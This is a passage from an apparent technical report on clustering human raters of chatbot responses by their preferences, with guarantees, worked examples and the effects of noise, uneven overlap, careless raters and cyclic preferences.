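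For 200 raters in two groups, with δ = 0.5 and no crowd noise, the first formula gives about 90,000 comparisons, or 2% of all possible triplets. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so the true requirement could be several times higher or lower. For a fixed number of groups, the requirement grows slightly faster than n. Any method needs at least order n comparisons, because every object must appear in at least one. The earlier theorem for 4K–AL required order n^3.5 ln n comparisons, but that was for recovering a whole tree.

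The second condition sets a minimum group size. If its constant were 1, the guarantee would cover 200 raters with δ = 0.5 only if each group had at least about 65 members, and even perfect separation would require at least 33. The guarantee would not cover a minority of ten raters, however many comparisons the analyst had.

More comparisons can't remove this limit. Perrot and colleagues note that beyond about n²/ε² comparisons, only the condition on δ matters. There are only n(n − 1)/2 similarities, and once the comparisons determine their order, the remaining uncertainty is in the similarities themselves.

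Crowd noise increases the number of comparisons needed more with a fixed dataset than with active comparisons. An active algorithm can repeat a question to average out mistakes quickly, so the number of comparisons it needs grows only with ln(1/ε). A fixed dataset usually contains each comparison once, which leads to the factor 1/ε². *A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* reports the same factor for approximately recovering a tree from passive triplets. Perrot and colleagues did not establish whether the factor is unavoidable.

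They argued that the limit on group size is close to necessary, citing a conjecture that no fast algorithm can recover many more than √n planted groups. But Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)*, recover more than √n groups in moderately sparse networks by counting how often a particular pattern of links connects two members. Few analysts of raters will need to find more than √n groups, since that is already about 14 groups for 200 raters.

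### Tests on simulated and real objects

In simulations with 1,000 objects in four groups, with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.75, AddS-3 and AddS-4 recovered every group exactly from about n(ln n)³ comparisons, or 330,000. This is about 0.07% of all triplets, and each pair of objects appeared in only 1.3 comparisons on average. Individual scores are nearly meaningless with so little data, but the program combines the scores of hundreds of objects in each group. With the same optimisation step, the kernel k₁ needed about 6 million triplets, and the kernel behind 4K–AL needed about 41 million quadruplets.

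A second test kept the number of triplets at about 2.3 million and varied the crowd noise. AddS-3 recovered the groups exactly even at ε = 0.25, where 62.5% of the answers were correct. With δ = 0.5 as well, an informative comparison pointed the right way 56% of the time. The kernel k₁ succeeded only above ε = 0.9, or 95% correct answers. The simulated mistakes were independent, so they tended to cancel.

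The shape of the distributions also affected the results, even though the theorem depends only on δ. Perrot and colleagues suggest that a theorem for particular distributions could be more precise.

Finding the number of groups took more data than sorting objects into a known number of groups. The researchers tried several numbers and kept the one whose solution looked most like a true partition. On 2,000 images of the ten handwritten digits, this procedure found three groups from about 116,000 triplets and nine from 6.7 million.

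They also used 12,112 human judgments of 60 cars. Apart from four outliers, each car was labelled as an SUV, a city car or a sports car, but the procedure chose two groups. When the researchers asked for two groups, the clustering methods largely agreed. The researchers suggest that people may have judged the cars by something else, such as colour or brand. Too few reliable answers could also have merged two real groups, as happened with the digits. An analyst clustering raters would have no labels to check whether the groups were the expected ones.

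### Groups planted in preferences

Wu and colleagues start from the labels themselves. In their model, n raters form r equal groups, and all of them judge one common set of m items, which here would be responses. Each group has its own Bradley–Terry scores for the responses. Each rater labels any given pair of responses with probability q. (Their paper uses ε for the share of labels that are missing, which has nothing to do with crowd noise.)

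A rater's labels form the same kind of list as in the kernel k₁, with one entry for each pair of responses. With 100 responses, the list has 4,950 entries. Clustering these lists directly works badly because most entries are missing and the others are noisy. Wu and colleagues instead compute a net-win vector, which has one entry for each response a:

net wins of a = (times the rater preferred a) − (times the rater preferred another response to a)

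They divide each entry by √m, which rescales the vector without affecting the clustering. The list of 4,950 entries becomes a vector of 100.

This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected result of a comparison is roughly proportional to the difference between the two scores when the scores are close together. The 4,950 expected results therefore depend almost linearly on the 100 scores and lie close to a 99-dimensional subspace. Computing net wins is equivalent to projecting a rater's list onto that subspace, which keeps the noise within it and discards the rest.

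If each rater labels 10% of the pairs, the noise in the full list has a typical length of about 22, which the projection reduces to about 3. The projection barely changes the distance between groups when scores are close together. Even in the opposite extreme, where raters always choose the response with the higher score, about 82% of the distance remains. The noise calculation doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, though net wins can miss differences between raters with cyclic preferences.

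A spectral step then removes more noise. Without noise, raters in the same group would have identical net-win vectors, so the table of raters and responses would have only r distinct rows. The algorithm replaces the table with the closest one of rank r, whose rows are all combinations of r basic patterns. It then groups raters whose rows are close together.

Wu and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of misassigned raters in each group is at most of order

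r · max(m, n) / (qm²)

The quantity qm² is about twice the number of labels per rater. If there are about as many responses as raters, each rater therefore needs on the order of r² labels, up to logarithmic factors, for the share of misassigned raters to be small. The theorem does not guarantee exact recovery, but the researchers also showed that a few misassigned raters do little harm to a group's estimated scores.

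The constants make the bound nearly useless at practical sizes. For 1,200 raters in four groups judging 1,200 responses, it guarantees nothing unless each rater gives more than 200,000 labels. The method looks more promising in simulations, where Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest number of labels that kept errors below 5% with 1,200 raters and 1,200 items. The spectral method needed far fewer labels when applied to net wins than to the full lists, and it also improved on net wins alone. K-means, a standard clustering method, never came close to finding the groups from the full lists.

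### Prompts with only a few responses

Chatbot data do not fit this model well. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so 1,200 comparable items would require 1,200 responses to one prompt. An analyst can compute net wins separately for each prompt, but the noise reduction then depends on how many responses each prompt has. With m responses, the projection keeps about 2/m of the squared noise, which is 2% for 100 responses and 50% for four. With two responses, the net wins are the label and its opposite, so the projection does not reduce the noise.

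If every rater has labelled the same landmark pairs, a model without response scores fits better. *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery* (Lyu and Gu, 2025) studies people who give yes-or-no answers to the same questions, where each group has its own probability of "yes" on each question. For raters, a question would be a response pair, and "yes" would mean choosing the first response. The pairs can belong to different prompts, and the probabilities need not follow any ranking.

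Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find initial groups with a spectral method.
2. Estimate each group's probability of "yes" on every question from its members' answers.
3. Move each person to the group that makes that person's answers most likely.

Lyu and Gu proved that, under mild conditions, this method recovers every group exactly with high probability, and that its error rate is close to the best possible. The number of questions can be much larger than the number of people. But everyone must answer every question, answers must be independent once the group is known, and members of a group must share the same probabilities. The method also assigns each person coordinates, so it doesn't meet the goal of using comparisons alone.

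A developer could group raters while still collecting labels. *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits* (2025) analyses an algorithm that learns from users' choices while deciding what to show them next. Once the algorithm has found the groups, the guaranteed limit on its losses from showing poor options depends on the number of groups instead of the number of users.

### Net wins are AddS-3 scores

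The two theorems are more closely connected than they look. Under the ideal-point reading, a label in which rater u prefers response a to response b becomes the triplet "u is closer to a than to b". Suppose an analyst puts raters and responses into one collection of objects and computes AddS-3 from these triplets. For a rater and a response, the definition gives

AddS-3(u, a) = Σ c(ua, ub) + Σ c(au, ar)

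The first sum runs over the other responses b, adding one each time u preferred a to b and subtracting one each time u preferred b to a, so it equals u's net wins for a. The second sum is zero because it uses only triplets anchored at a response, and preference labels contain none. AddS-3 between u and a therefore equals a's entry in u's net-win vector before the division by √m.

For two raters u and v, the definition gives

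AddS-3(u, v) = Σ c(uv, ur) + Σ c(vu, vr)

Every term compares the closeness of u and v with something else. No preference label does this, so every term is zero.

Suppose Ana ranks three responses formal, friendly, funny; Ben ranks them formal, funny, friendly; and Carla ranks them funny, friendly, formal. Each has labelled all three pairs, which gives these AddS-3 scores.

| | Formal | Friendly | Funny | Ana | Ben | Carla |
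|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 2 | 0 | −2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| **Carla** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

Ana and Ben agree on two of the three pairs, while Ana and Carla agree on none, but both pairs of raters have a score of zero. Collecting more labels would not change either score. AddS-4 has the same problem, because no label provides a quadruplet that includes a pair of raters.

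The guarantee of Perrot and colleagues does not apply to raw preference labels, because their theorem assumes that every comparison among the objects is equally likely to appear in the data, and here all comparisons between raters are missing. The more general proposition doesn't apply either, because the matrix of scores between raters contains only zeros, which makes Δ₁ zero, and then no value of λ satisfies the condition.

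The response columns of the table still contain information about the groups. Multiplying two raters' net wins for each response and adding the products gives 4 for Ana and Ben, −8 for Ana and Carla, and −4 for Ben and Carla. The spectral method of Wu and colleagues uses these relationships between whole rows, so it can find groups of raters from labels that contain no information that AddS-3 can use.

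An analyst could instead cluster raters and responses together, placing each rater with the responses they favour, though neither theorem covers this task. The method must put each response in one group, even a response that both groups like and that would fit equally well in either.

### Comparisons between pairs of raters

To use AddS-3 or AddS-4 on raters, the analyst must derive comparisons such as "Ana is more like Ben than like Carla" from agreement rates. Perrot and colleagues recommend a similar step when the similarities are already known. Most earlier theorems for such data assume that the similarities follow a particular kind of distribution. Converting the similarities to comparisons avoids that assumption, because the guarantee holds for any continuous distributions with enough separation.

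An analyst with a complete table of agreement rates can compute AddS-4 scores without listing the comparisons. If there are P pairs of raters and no ties, the pair in position t, counting from the least similar, wins t − 1 comparisons and loses P − t, so its score is 2t − P − 1. Computing AddS-4 from every possible comparison therefore replaces each agreement rate with its rank, on a scale centred at zero.

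AddS-3 ranks the rates separately for each rater. The score for Ana and Ben depends on where Ben ranks among the raters most like Ana and where Ana ranks among those most like Ben.

A computer compares two agreement rates without error, so ε is 1 for derived comparisons. Raters' mistakes affect the rates, which reduces δ instead. If the table is complete, the number of comparisons is not a concern either, and the guarantee depends on whether δ is large enough for the smallest group.

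However, agreement rates don't fully match the planted model, which rules out ties and, like the planted hierarchy, draws every similarity independently.

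## Whether the guarantees survive noisy and inconsistent labels

The guarantee of Perrot and colleagues holds for similarities that never tie, are independent of one another and follow the same distribution throughout a group. Agreement rates between raters break all three conditions. The analyst can easily break ties by adding a tiny random number to every rate. Some of the other departures only increase the number of labels needed, but others put raters in the wrong order however many labels there are.

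### How slips narrow the gap between groups

Suppose two groups have opposite preferences on a share d of response pairs and the same preferences on the rest. Every rater slips with probability e, meaning that they choose against their own preference, and slips are independent. Two raters from the same group then agree if neither slips or both do, which has probability

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

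Raters from opposite groups also agree with probability a on uncontested pairs. On a contested pair they agree only if exactly one of them slips, which has probability 1 − a. Within-group agreement therefore exceeds between-group agreement by

a − [(1 − d)a + d(1 − a)] = d(2a − 1) = d(1 − 2e)²

The factor is squared because every agreement depends on two labels, and either can be wrong. A slip rate of 15% leaves 49% of the original gap, and a slip rate of 30% leaves only 16%.

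The remaining gap is easier to detect when raters share more response pairs. With e = 0.15 and 20 shared pairs, each contested with probability d = 0.3, two raters from the same group agree on 14.9 pairs on average and two from opposite groups on 12.0, but each count typically varies by about two by chance. The same-group raters agree on more pairs than the opposite-group raters 84% of the time if a coin flip breaks ties, so the separation δ is 0.68.

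The table gives δ for several cases. The last column gives √(n ln n)/δ, the smallest group the theorem would cover among n = 500 raters if its unstated constant were 1.

| Slip rate | Shared pairs | Gap in agreement | δ | Smallest group covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20 | 14.7 points | 0.68 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 10.8 points | 0.52 | 107 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 4.8 points | 0.24 | about 230 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 14.7 points | 0.37 | about 150 |

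At a slip rate of 0.3, the theorem would cover little except a nearly even split of the 500 raters. Raising δ from 0.24 back to 0.68 would take about 210 shared pairs instead of 20, so doubling the slip rate requires about ten times as much overlap.

Choosing more contested response pairs is a cheaper remedy. If all 20 shared pairs were contested, δ would be above 0.99 at a slip rate of 0.15 and about 0.69 at 0.3.

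### How often raters contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If slips are independent, these figures imply slip rates of about 0.20 overall, 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones. The table's rows for 0.15 and 0.30 therefore roughly describe strong and slight preferences.

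An analyst can also calculate the gap between groups from the repeat rate, without estimating the slip rate. If r is the chance that a rater makes the same choice twice, then 2r − 1 equals (1 − 2e)², and the gap is d(2r − 1). A repeat rate of 68% leaves 36% of the original gap.

With only 75 repeats, the 95% range for r runs from about 57% to 79%, so between 15% and 57% of the gap could remain. The true uncertainty is larger because so few people took part. Raters could answer "about the same", and the study counted switching to that answer as inconsistent, so a forced choice would probably have given a somewhat higher r. But raters' memory of the first session could have raised the measured rate.

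The repeat rate also has to be measured on contested pairs. Suppose 30% of pairs are contested (d = 0.3), and raters slip 30% of the time on those and 5% of the time on the rest. The average slip rate is 12.5%, which would give an estimated gap of 17 points between within-group and between-group agreement. The true gap is 4.8 points, because slips on uncontested pairs lower both kinds of agreement equally and so don't affect the gap.

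*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a related pattern when training reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Flipping the 30% of labels with the narrowest score margins eliminated almost all of what the models learned, while flipping the 30% with the widest margins preserved most of it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a changed answer isn't always a mistake, because raters often have no preference to begin with. They looked at people who had scored very similar items twice on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of the repeats were inconsistent, as were 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the text was identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

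Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, or answers with no opinion behind them. They judged that in another 14 the rater had constructed a preference on the spot, for instance by treating a neutral answer about a celebrity as balanced one day and evasive the next. These proportions may not apply to ordinary preference data, because identical text is most likely to recur in short exchanges such as greetings. A change of 15 points also may not reverse a choice between two responses.

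The distinction still matters for finding groups. A repeat rate of 68% could mean that raters slip 20% of the time on every pair, or that they answer at random on 64% of pairs and consistently on the rest. If contested pairs are spread evenly, the average gap is the same in both cases. But in the second case, the analyst can recover the full gap by dropping the pairs that raters answer at random. This doesn't work in the first case, because every pair is equally noisy.

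Inconsistency is common in other annotation work as well. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's labels for techniques of social influence before and after a period of annotation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, and their agreement with one another was about 0.32. Experts were more consistent than non-experts, at 0.51 against 0.39. Some of the changes may be improvements from learning, but they would still lower the agreement rates that a clustering method uses.

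### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a question averages out mistakes only if the answers are independent. Addanki and colleagues instead assume persistent noise, where an answer is wrong with a fixed probability below one half and asking again always produces the same answer.

Errors that recur when a rater repeats a comparison don't by themselves weaken a guarantee for passive data, which doesn't rely on repeated comparisons. They do matter to an analyst who hopes to clean up labels by collecting them again. A rater who always picks the longer response will do the same on the second day, so their labels will be highly consistent, and nothing in them will distinguish the habit from a real preference for long answers.

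Asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much either. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. This suggests that a confirmation screen would catch few mistakes, though it doesn't show that the first choices were careless.

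Raychaudhury and colleagues also assume persistent errors, but they further assume that each error has a probability below one quarter and that errors in different comparisons are independent. Comparisons between agreement rates can violate both of these further assumptions. With d = 0.3, 20 shared pairs and a slip rate of 0.3, a comparison between a same-group couple and an opposite-group couple is wrong 38% of the time. The errors also aren't independent, because many comparisons use the same agreement rate.

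The adversarial model of Addanki and colleagues allows dependent errors. When two distances are within a factor of 1 + μ of each other, an adversary can decide which one is reported as larger. If they are further apart, the comparison is always correct. With single or complete linkage, each merge is then within a factor of (1 + μ)³ of the best available merge.

For raters, we can treat the disagreement rate as a distance. At a slip rate of 0.15, the long-run disagreement rates are 25.5% within groups and 40.2% between them, a ratio of 1.58. The methods would be safe with μ up to about 0.16, but only if every comparison between rates that differ by more than a factor of 1 + μ were correct. When raters share 20 pairs, even comparing the rate for two raters in the same group with the rate for two in opposite groups gives the wrong answer 16% of the time. The adversarial model allows errors to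 be dependent but requires much more accurate agreement rates than most datasets could provide.

### One rater's labels affect many agreement rates

Ana's slips affect Ana's agreement with both Ben and Carla, so the two rates tend to err together. When three raters from one group label the same pairs, the correlation between two such rates is

(1 − 2e)² / (1 + (1 − 2e)²)

or about 0.33 at a slip rate of 0.15. The theorem assumes that it is zero.

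A correlation this large makes averaging much less effective. In a group of 250 raters with 20 shared pairs, Ana's average agreement with the other 249 would typically be off by 0.6 percentage points if the agreement rates were independent, but it is typically off by 5.6 points because her own slips don't average out. The deterministic proposition of Perrot and colleagues doesn't assume independence, but it applies only when the average error is at most a sixth of the gap, or about 2.5 points here, and a typical rater's error is larger than that.

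A cruder argument, like the one behind the theorem for single and complete linkage, avoids the problem. Both methods find the groups if no rate strays from its expected value by as much as half the gap. The chance that at least one of many rates strays is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. Combining this with a standard bound on each rate, known as Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sufficient overlap of

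m ≥ 2 ln(C/η) / g²

where C is the number of couples of raters, η is the allowed chance of failure and g is the gap. For 500 raters, a 5% chance of failure and the 14.7-point gap, every two raters need about 1,360 shared pairs. If all the shared pairs are contested, the gap is 49 points and about 123 are enough. The argument requires slips to be independent from one response pair to the next and equally likely for all raters. It places no limit on the size of a group, and overlap can vary as long as the smallest one reaches m.

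*Jointly Clustering Rows and Columns of Binary Matrices* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives a guarantee with similar logic for a table of likes and dislikes in which users and films both form groups. Noise flips each rating independently, and most ratings are missing. Because the randomness is in the ratings, the analysis allows for dependence between users' similarities. One method matches each user with the users who gave the most ratings identical to theirs. It recovers all the groups exactly if the average number of films that two users have both rated exceeds a constant times ln n.

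Xu and colleagues also show that comparing two users at a time wastes information. They analysed an exhaustive search for the partition with the fewest disagreements inside groups. Without rating errors, the search succeeds when the average overlap multiplied by the group size exceeds a constant times ln n. It might therefore use other users' ratings to correctly group two members of a large group who have rated no films in common. The search takes far too long to run on real data, but spectral methods also combine evidence from the whole group and are practical when groups are large.

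These results assume that all users are about equally reliable and that ratings are missing independently and at roughly the same rate. Groups in this model also disagree on half of the films on average, which is more than one would expect of people judging chatbot responses.

### Uneven overlap

Preference datasets also violate the assumption of even sampling, since some pairs of raters have judged far more of the same response pairs than others. This can cause serious errors in linkage, because raters with few response pairs in common often have extreme agreement rates.

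Suppose 500 raters form two equal groups with d = 0.3 and a slip rate of 0.15, and that 99% of pairs of raters share 20 comparisons while the other 1% share only three. Among opposite-group pairs that share 20 comparisons, about two will agree on all of them. Among the 625 or so that share three, about 134 will. Single linkage merges pairs with perfect agreement first, so it joins the two groups almost immediately, mostly because of pairs that share only three comparisons. Complete linkage has the opposite problem, because about ten same-group pairs that share three comparisons will disagree on all three, and each can keep two parts of a group separate until late in the tree.

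One remedy is to shrink each rate towards the average, with more shrinkage where there is less data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this standard correction to raters' scores. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of the estimate. The rest of the weight goes to the population average. On PRISM, adjusting a reward model's predictions separately for each rater reduced the error by 7.0% compared with one adjustment for everyone. With shrinkage, the reduction was 8.6%.

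The same formula works for agreement rates. In the example, the average rate is 67%. A rate of three out of three shrinks from 100% to 69%, while 17 out of 20 shrinks from 85% to 73% and now ranks higher. Shrinkage uses the size of the rates and not just their order, so it has to happen before the analyst converts them into comparisons. Shrinkage would leave the order unchanged if everyone had the same overlap.

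Another option is to connect raters only when there is enough evidence that they are alike. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) presents such an algorithm for fixed datasets. The algorithm assumes the Bradley–Terry model and describes each response by a list of known features. For each rater, it estimates a weight on every feature and a margin of error. It connects two raters only if the distance between their estimated weights, plus a multiple of both margins, is below a threshold.

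The margin depends on the feature combination that the rater's labels cover worst, not just on the number of labels. A rater who has labeled a thousand pairs that differ only in length will still have a wide margin, because those labels contain no information about the rater's taste in tone. If the threshold is no larger than the true distance between groups, the algorithm will, with high probability, connect only members of the same group, but it may leave many raters unconnected.

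Assuming that people share preferences until the data shows otherwise is riskier than assuming they differ. *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits* (2025) describes a method that first connects everyone and then cuts the links between people who clearly differ. Estimates for people with little data have wide margins of error, so the method keeps their links and can put them in a group with different preferences.

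If a few more labels can be collected, Liu and colleagues recommend choosing response pairs that cover the feature combination a rater's existing labels cover least. When poor coverage of a few combinations is the main problem, one such label can be as useful as *d* ordinary labels, where *d* is the number of features.

No published proof appears to cover comparisons derived from agreement rates when those comparisons are dependent and based on small, very uneven overlaps. Xu and colleagues account for the dependence, as do Wu and colleagues with net-win vectors, but both assume even sampling. Liu and colleagues allow uneven data but need features and a fitted model. *Preference Completion* (2015) also allows some comparisons to be more likely to appear than others. It proves that about r(1 + items/raters) comparisons per rater are necessary and, up to logarithmic factors, sufficient to estimate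 everyone's preferences, where r is the number of basic patterns that combine to produce those preferences. But its method estimates preference scores and does not require raters to form groups.

Discarding unreliable comparisons doesn't restore the guarantee of Perrot and colleagues either. The remaining comparisons mostly involve couples with large overlaps, so the sampling is even less uniform. Those couples also appear in more comparisons, which can make their AddS scores more strongly positive or negative. Dividing each score by its number of comparisons would be a sensible correction, but the theorem doesn't cover the corrected scores.

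### Careless raters

The planted model assumes that similarities between raters in the same group all follow the same distribution, so it cannot represent raters who take different amounts of care. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read responses before choosing, found signs that such differences exist. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text. Those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which the paper interprets as indecision, disagreed more often.

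Suppose half the members of each group are careful and slip 10% of the time, while the other half slip 40% of the time. With d = 0.3, their long-run agreement rates are as follows.

| | Careful, same group | Careful, other group | Careless, same group | Careless, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful rater** | 82% | 63% | 58% | 53% |
| **Careless rater** | 58% | 53% | 52% | 51% |

A careful rater agrees more often with careful members of the other group than with careless members of their own. Single, complete and average linkage will therefore all merge the careful raters from both groups before adding the careless ones, and more labels make this result more certain. Triplets cancel the effect of the anchor's own carelessness, but a careful anchor still ranks careful members of the other group above careless members of their own.

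Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Non-Parametric Learning to Rank* that the raters who agree most often with someone may not be the ones most like them, even with unlimited data and no careless raters. In their model, people and items have positions on a line, and people tend to prefer nearby items but choose with some randomness. For example, a rater at 0.5 slightly prefers an item at 0.4 to one at 0.7. This rater agrees 50.1% of the time with someone in the same position and 50.4% of the time with someone at 0.3, whose stronger preference makes their choices more predictable. When the items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, anyone in the outer quarters of the line agrees most often with someone at the very end.

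Like the kernel in 4K–AL, their remedy compares how two raters relate to everyone else, here using agreement rates. Liu and colleagues proved that this finds the right neighbours when positions lie on a line, raters are spread fairly evenly along it, and each rater ranks a substantial share of the items.

Using the order of the agreement rates can work even better in the example with careless raters, because the two rows of the table have different percentages but the same order. A careless member of a group therefore ranks the other raters in the same order as a careful member does, while members of the other group rank them differently. An analyst could derive triplets such as "Ana is more like Ben than like Carla" and use the kernel k₁ to compare these rankings. With unlimited labels, differences in carelessness would then have no effect, which is an advantage over using raw rates. In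 a small dataset, however, careless raters' rankings will be very noisy.

The optimisation step of Perrot and colleagues also works on this example. With unlimited labels and equal numbers of the four kinds of rater, both AddS-3 and AddS-4 score the true division higher than any other way of sorting the four kinds into two groups, including separating careful raters from careless ones.

None of this works if careless raters share a habit. Raters who save time by always choosing the longer response will agree with each other almost perfectly and look like a very distinct group. So will raters who always choose the left-hand response, unless the developer randomises the positions separately for each rater.

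Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' consistency can be related to how harmful they judge prompts to be. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A clustering method might therefore find a "permissive" group made up partly of inconsistent raters. However, the scale could explain some of the association, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so an analyst can't easily identify inconsistent raters in advance.

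### Raters whose judgments depend on their circumstances

A rater's preferences may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or exposure to distressing material could alter which responses people reward. They add the rater's state, s, to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of preferring y to y′ is σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s)). If states vary independently, they add noise around a stable preference. But if many raters work under the same conditions, their labels could shift together.

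This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but report no measured effect. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from choosing between responses.

If the effect is real, it could create groups where no lasting difference exists. Suppose all raters have the same tastes, but half of them work during a stressful month and come to prefer the warmer response on 20% of pairs. At a slip rate of 0.15, agreement within each half would exceed agreement between them by about 10 points. That gap could lead a clustering method to report two groups, and the repeat rate would not show that the difference was temporary if the second session took place in the same month. A developer could check whether the groups last by having everyone label some of the landmark pairs in two separate periods and clustering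 each period's labels. If raters change groups when their conditions change, the clusters reflect those conditions more than lasting differences between raters.

### Small groups

If the theorem's constant is 1, the minimum group size for 500 raters is about 56, even with perfect separation. Other results for noisy comparisons have similar limits. The k-center algorithm of Addanki and colleagues, which chooses k central objects to keep every object close to one of them, requires clusters of order √n under persistent noise, or about 22 raters here if its constant is also 1.

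Small groups can still be found in some cases. If δ is 1, every same-group couple is more similar than every opposite-group couple, and linkage can recover groups of any size, including those the theorem excludes. The condition for the matching method that Xu and colleagues describe has no minimum group size. *A Channel Coding Perspective of Collaborative Filtering* (Aditya, Dabeer and Dey, 2009) found a much lower threshold for tables of noisy and missing ratings. In its model, a cluster is a block of the table with the same underlying rating throughout. Recovery is impossible if the largest cluster is smaller than a constant times the logarithm of the table's size, and an efficient method works if the smallest cluster is larger than another constant times that logarithm. Because a block spans items as well as raters, more labels can make up for having few raters.

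Label noise makes it hard to find response pairs that separate a minority from everyone else. If 5% of raters hold the opposite preference on a pair and every rater mislabels 15% of the time, 18.5% of labels go against the majority, compared with 15% on an uncontested pair. With 500 labels per pair, that 3.5-point difference is only about twice the sampling error, so a pilot round that looks for evenly split pairs would probably miss the pairs that separate the minority.

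Recruiting more raters helps if the minority's share stays the same, because the minority's size then grows faster than the theorem's threshold. But with δ at 0.68 and the constant at 1, a 5% minority would meet the condition only once there were about 7,750 raters. A developer who suspects that a particular minority exists would do better to recruit more of its members and write prompts on which they are likely to disagree with the majority.

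## What non-transitive preferences change

Preferences are transitive if a rater who prefers response a to b, and b to c, also prefers a to c. Scores can represent only transitive preferences, because they put all the responses in a single order. Real choices sometimes form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a. The effect on clustering depends on whether the cycle is in one rater's choices, in the comparisons between raters, or in the majority votes of the whole pool.

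### Two groups with opposite cycles

A rater might prefer a to b because a is more accurate, b to c because b is shorter, and c to a because c is friendlier. None of these choices has to be a mistake, and the rater could make the same three choices on another day.

Suppose half the raters have this cycle, the other half have the reverse, and everyone labels all three response pairs.

| | a or b | b or c | c or a | Net wins of a, b and c |
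|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | a | b | c | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Second group** | b | c | a | 0, 0, 0 |

Every response wins once and loses once with every rater, so each rater's net-win vector (each response's wins minus its losses) is zero. The spectral method of Wu and colleagues could not tell the raters apart, however many there were. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to either group alone would give the three responses equal scores, and so would assign a 50% probability to each choice even though the group always makes it the same way.

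Agreement rates separate the groups perfectly. Two raters from the same group agree on all three pairs, and two from opposite groups agree on none. An agreement rate compares two raters' labels one response pair at a time, so it doesn't matter whether either rater's choices fit into a ranking. For the same reason, the earlier formula for how random slips narrow the gap between groups also holds here.

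### The score-like part and the cyclic part

The example is extreme, but any rater's labels can be split into a part that scores can represent and a part that they can't. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, worked out this split for pairwise rankings in general. Write +1 if a rater chose a over b and −1 if the rater chose b. Then

label(a, b) = [s(a) − s(b)] + cyclic remainder

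where the scores s are the ones that fit the labels best by least squares. If the rater has labelled every pair among m responses, s(a) is just a's net wins divided by m. The remainder adds up to zero for every response, so net wins contain no trace of it. In the opposite-cycles example, the scores are all zero and the remainder is everything.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two parts are orthogonal, which means that they contribute separately to any comparison between two raters. For raters u and v who have both labelled all the pairs, it follows that

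agreements − disagreements = (1/m) Σ n_u(a) n_v(a) + overlap of the cyclic parts

where n_u(a) is rater u's net wins for response a. For two raters with opposite cycles, the sum is 0 and the cyclic overlap is −3. Ana and Ben, who ranked three responses earlier and agreed on two of the three pairs, get 4/3 from their net wins and −1/3 from the cyclic parts, which gives the correct difference of 1.

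Ana and Ben have cyclic parts even though both gave consistent rankings, because a label records which response won but not by how much. For a strict ranking of three responses, the remainder makes up one ninth of the total squared size. A nonzero remainder therefore doesn't prove that a rater chose in a circle. To count actual cycles, Jiang and colleagues quote a classical formula for the number of circular triads, or sets of three responses in which each beats one of the others:

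m(m² − 1)/24 − (1/8) Σ n(a)²

With four responses, net wins of 3, 1, −1 and −3 give no circular triads, and net wins of 1, 1, −1 and −1 give two. In the opposite-cycles example, the formula gives one circular triad for every rater, so a reader can tell from net wins that both groups have a cycle, but not that the cycles run in opposite directions.

Reducing labels to net wins removes noise by discarding the cyclic part, which helps most when a prompt has many responses. Prompts in preference datasets rarely have more than four. With so few responses, the reduction removes much less noise and can remove real differences between raters. Agreement counts are safer unless the analyst has good reason to think that raters' preferences follow scores.

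Jiang and colleagues used the split to check whether a ranking pooled from many voters is trustworthy, and said their methods do not address how to cluster voters.

### Cycles among similarity comparisons

Agreement rates are numbers, so comparisons between them can't form a cycle. If raters A and B agree more often than C and D, and C and D agree more often than E and F, then A and B also agree more often than E and F.

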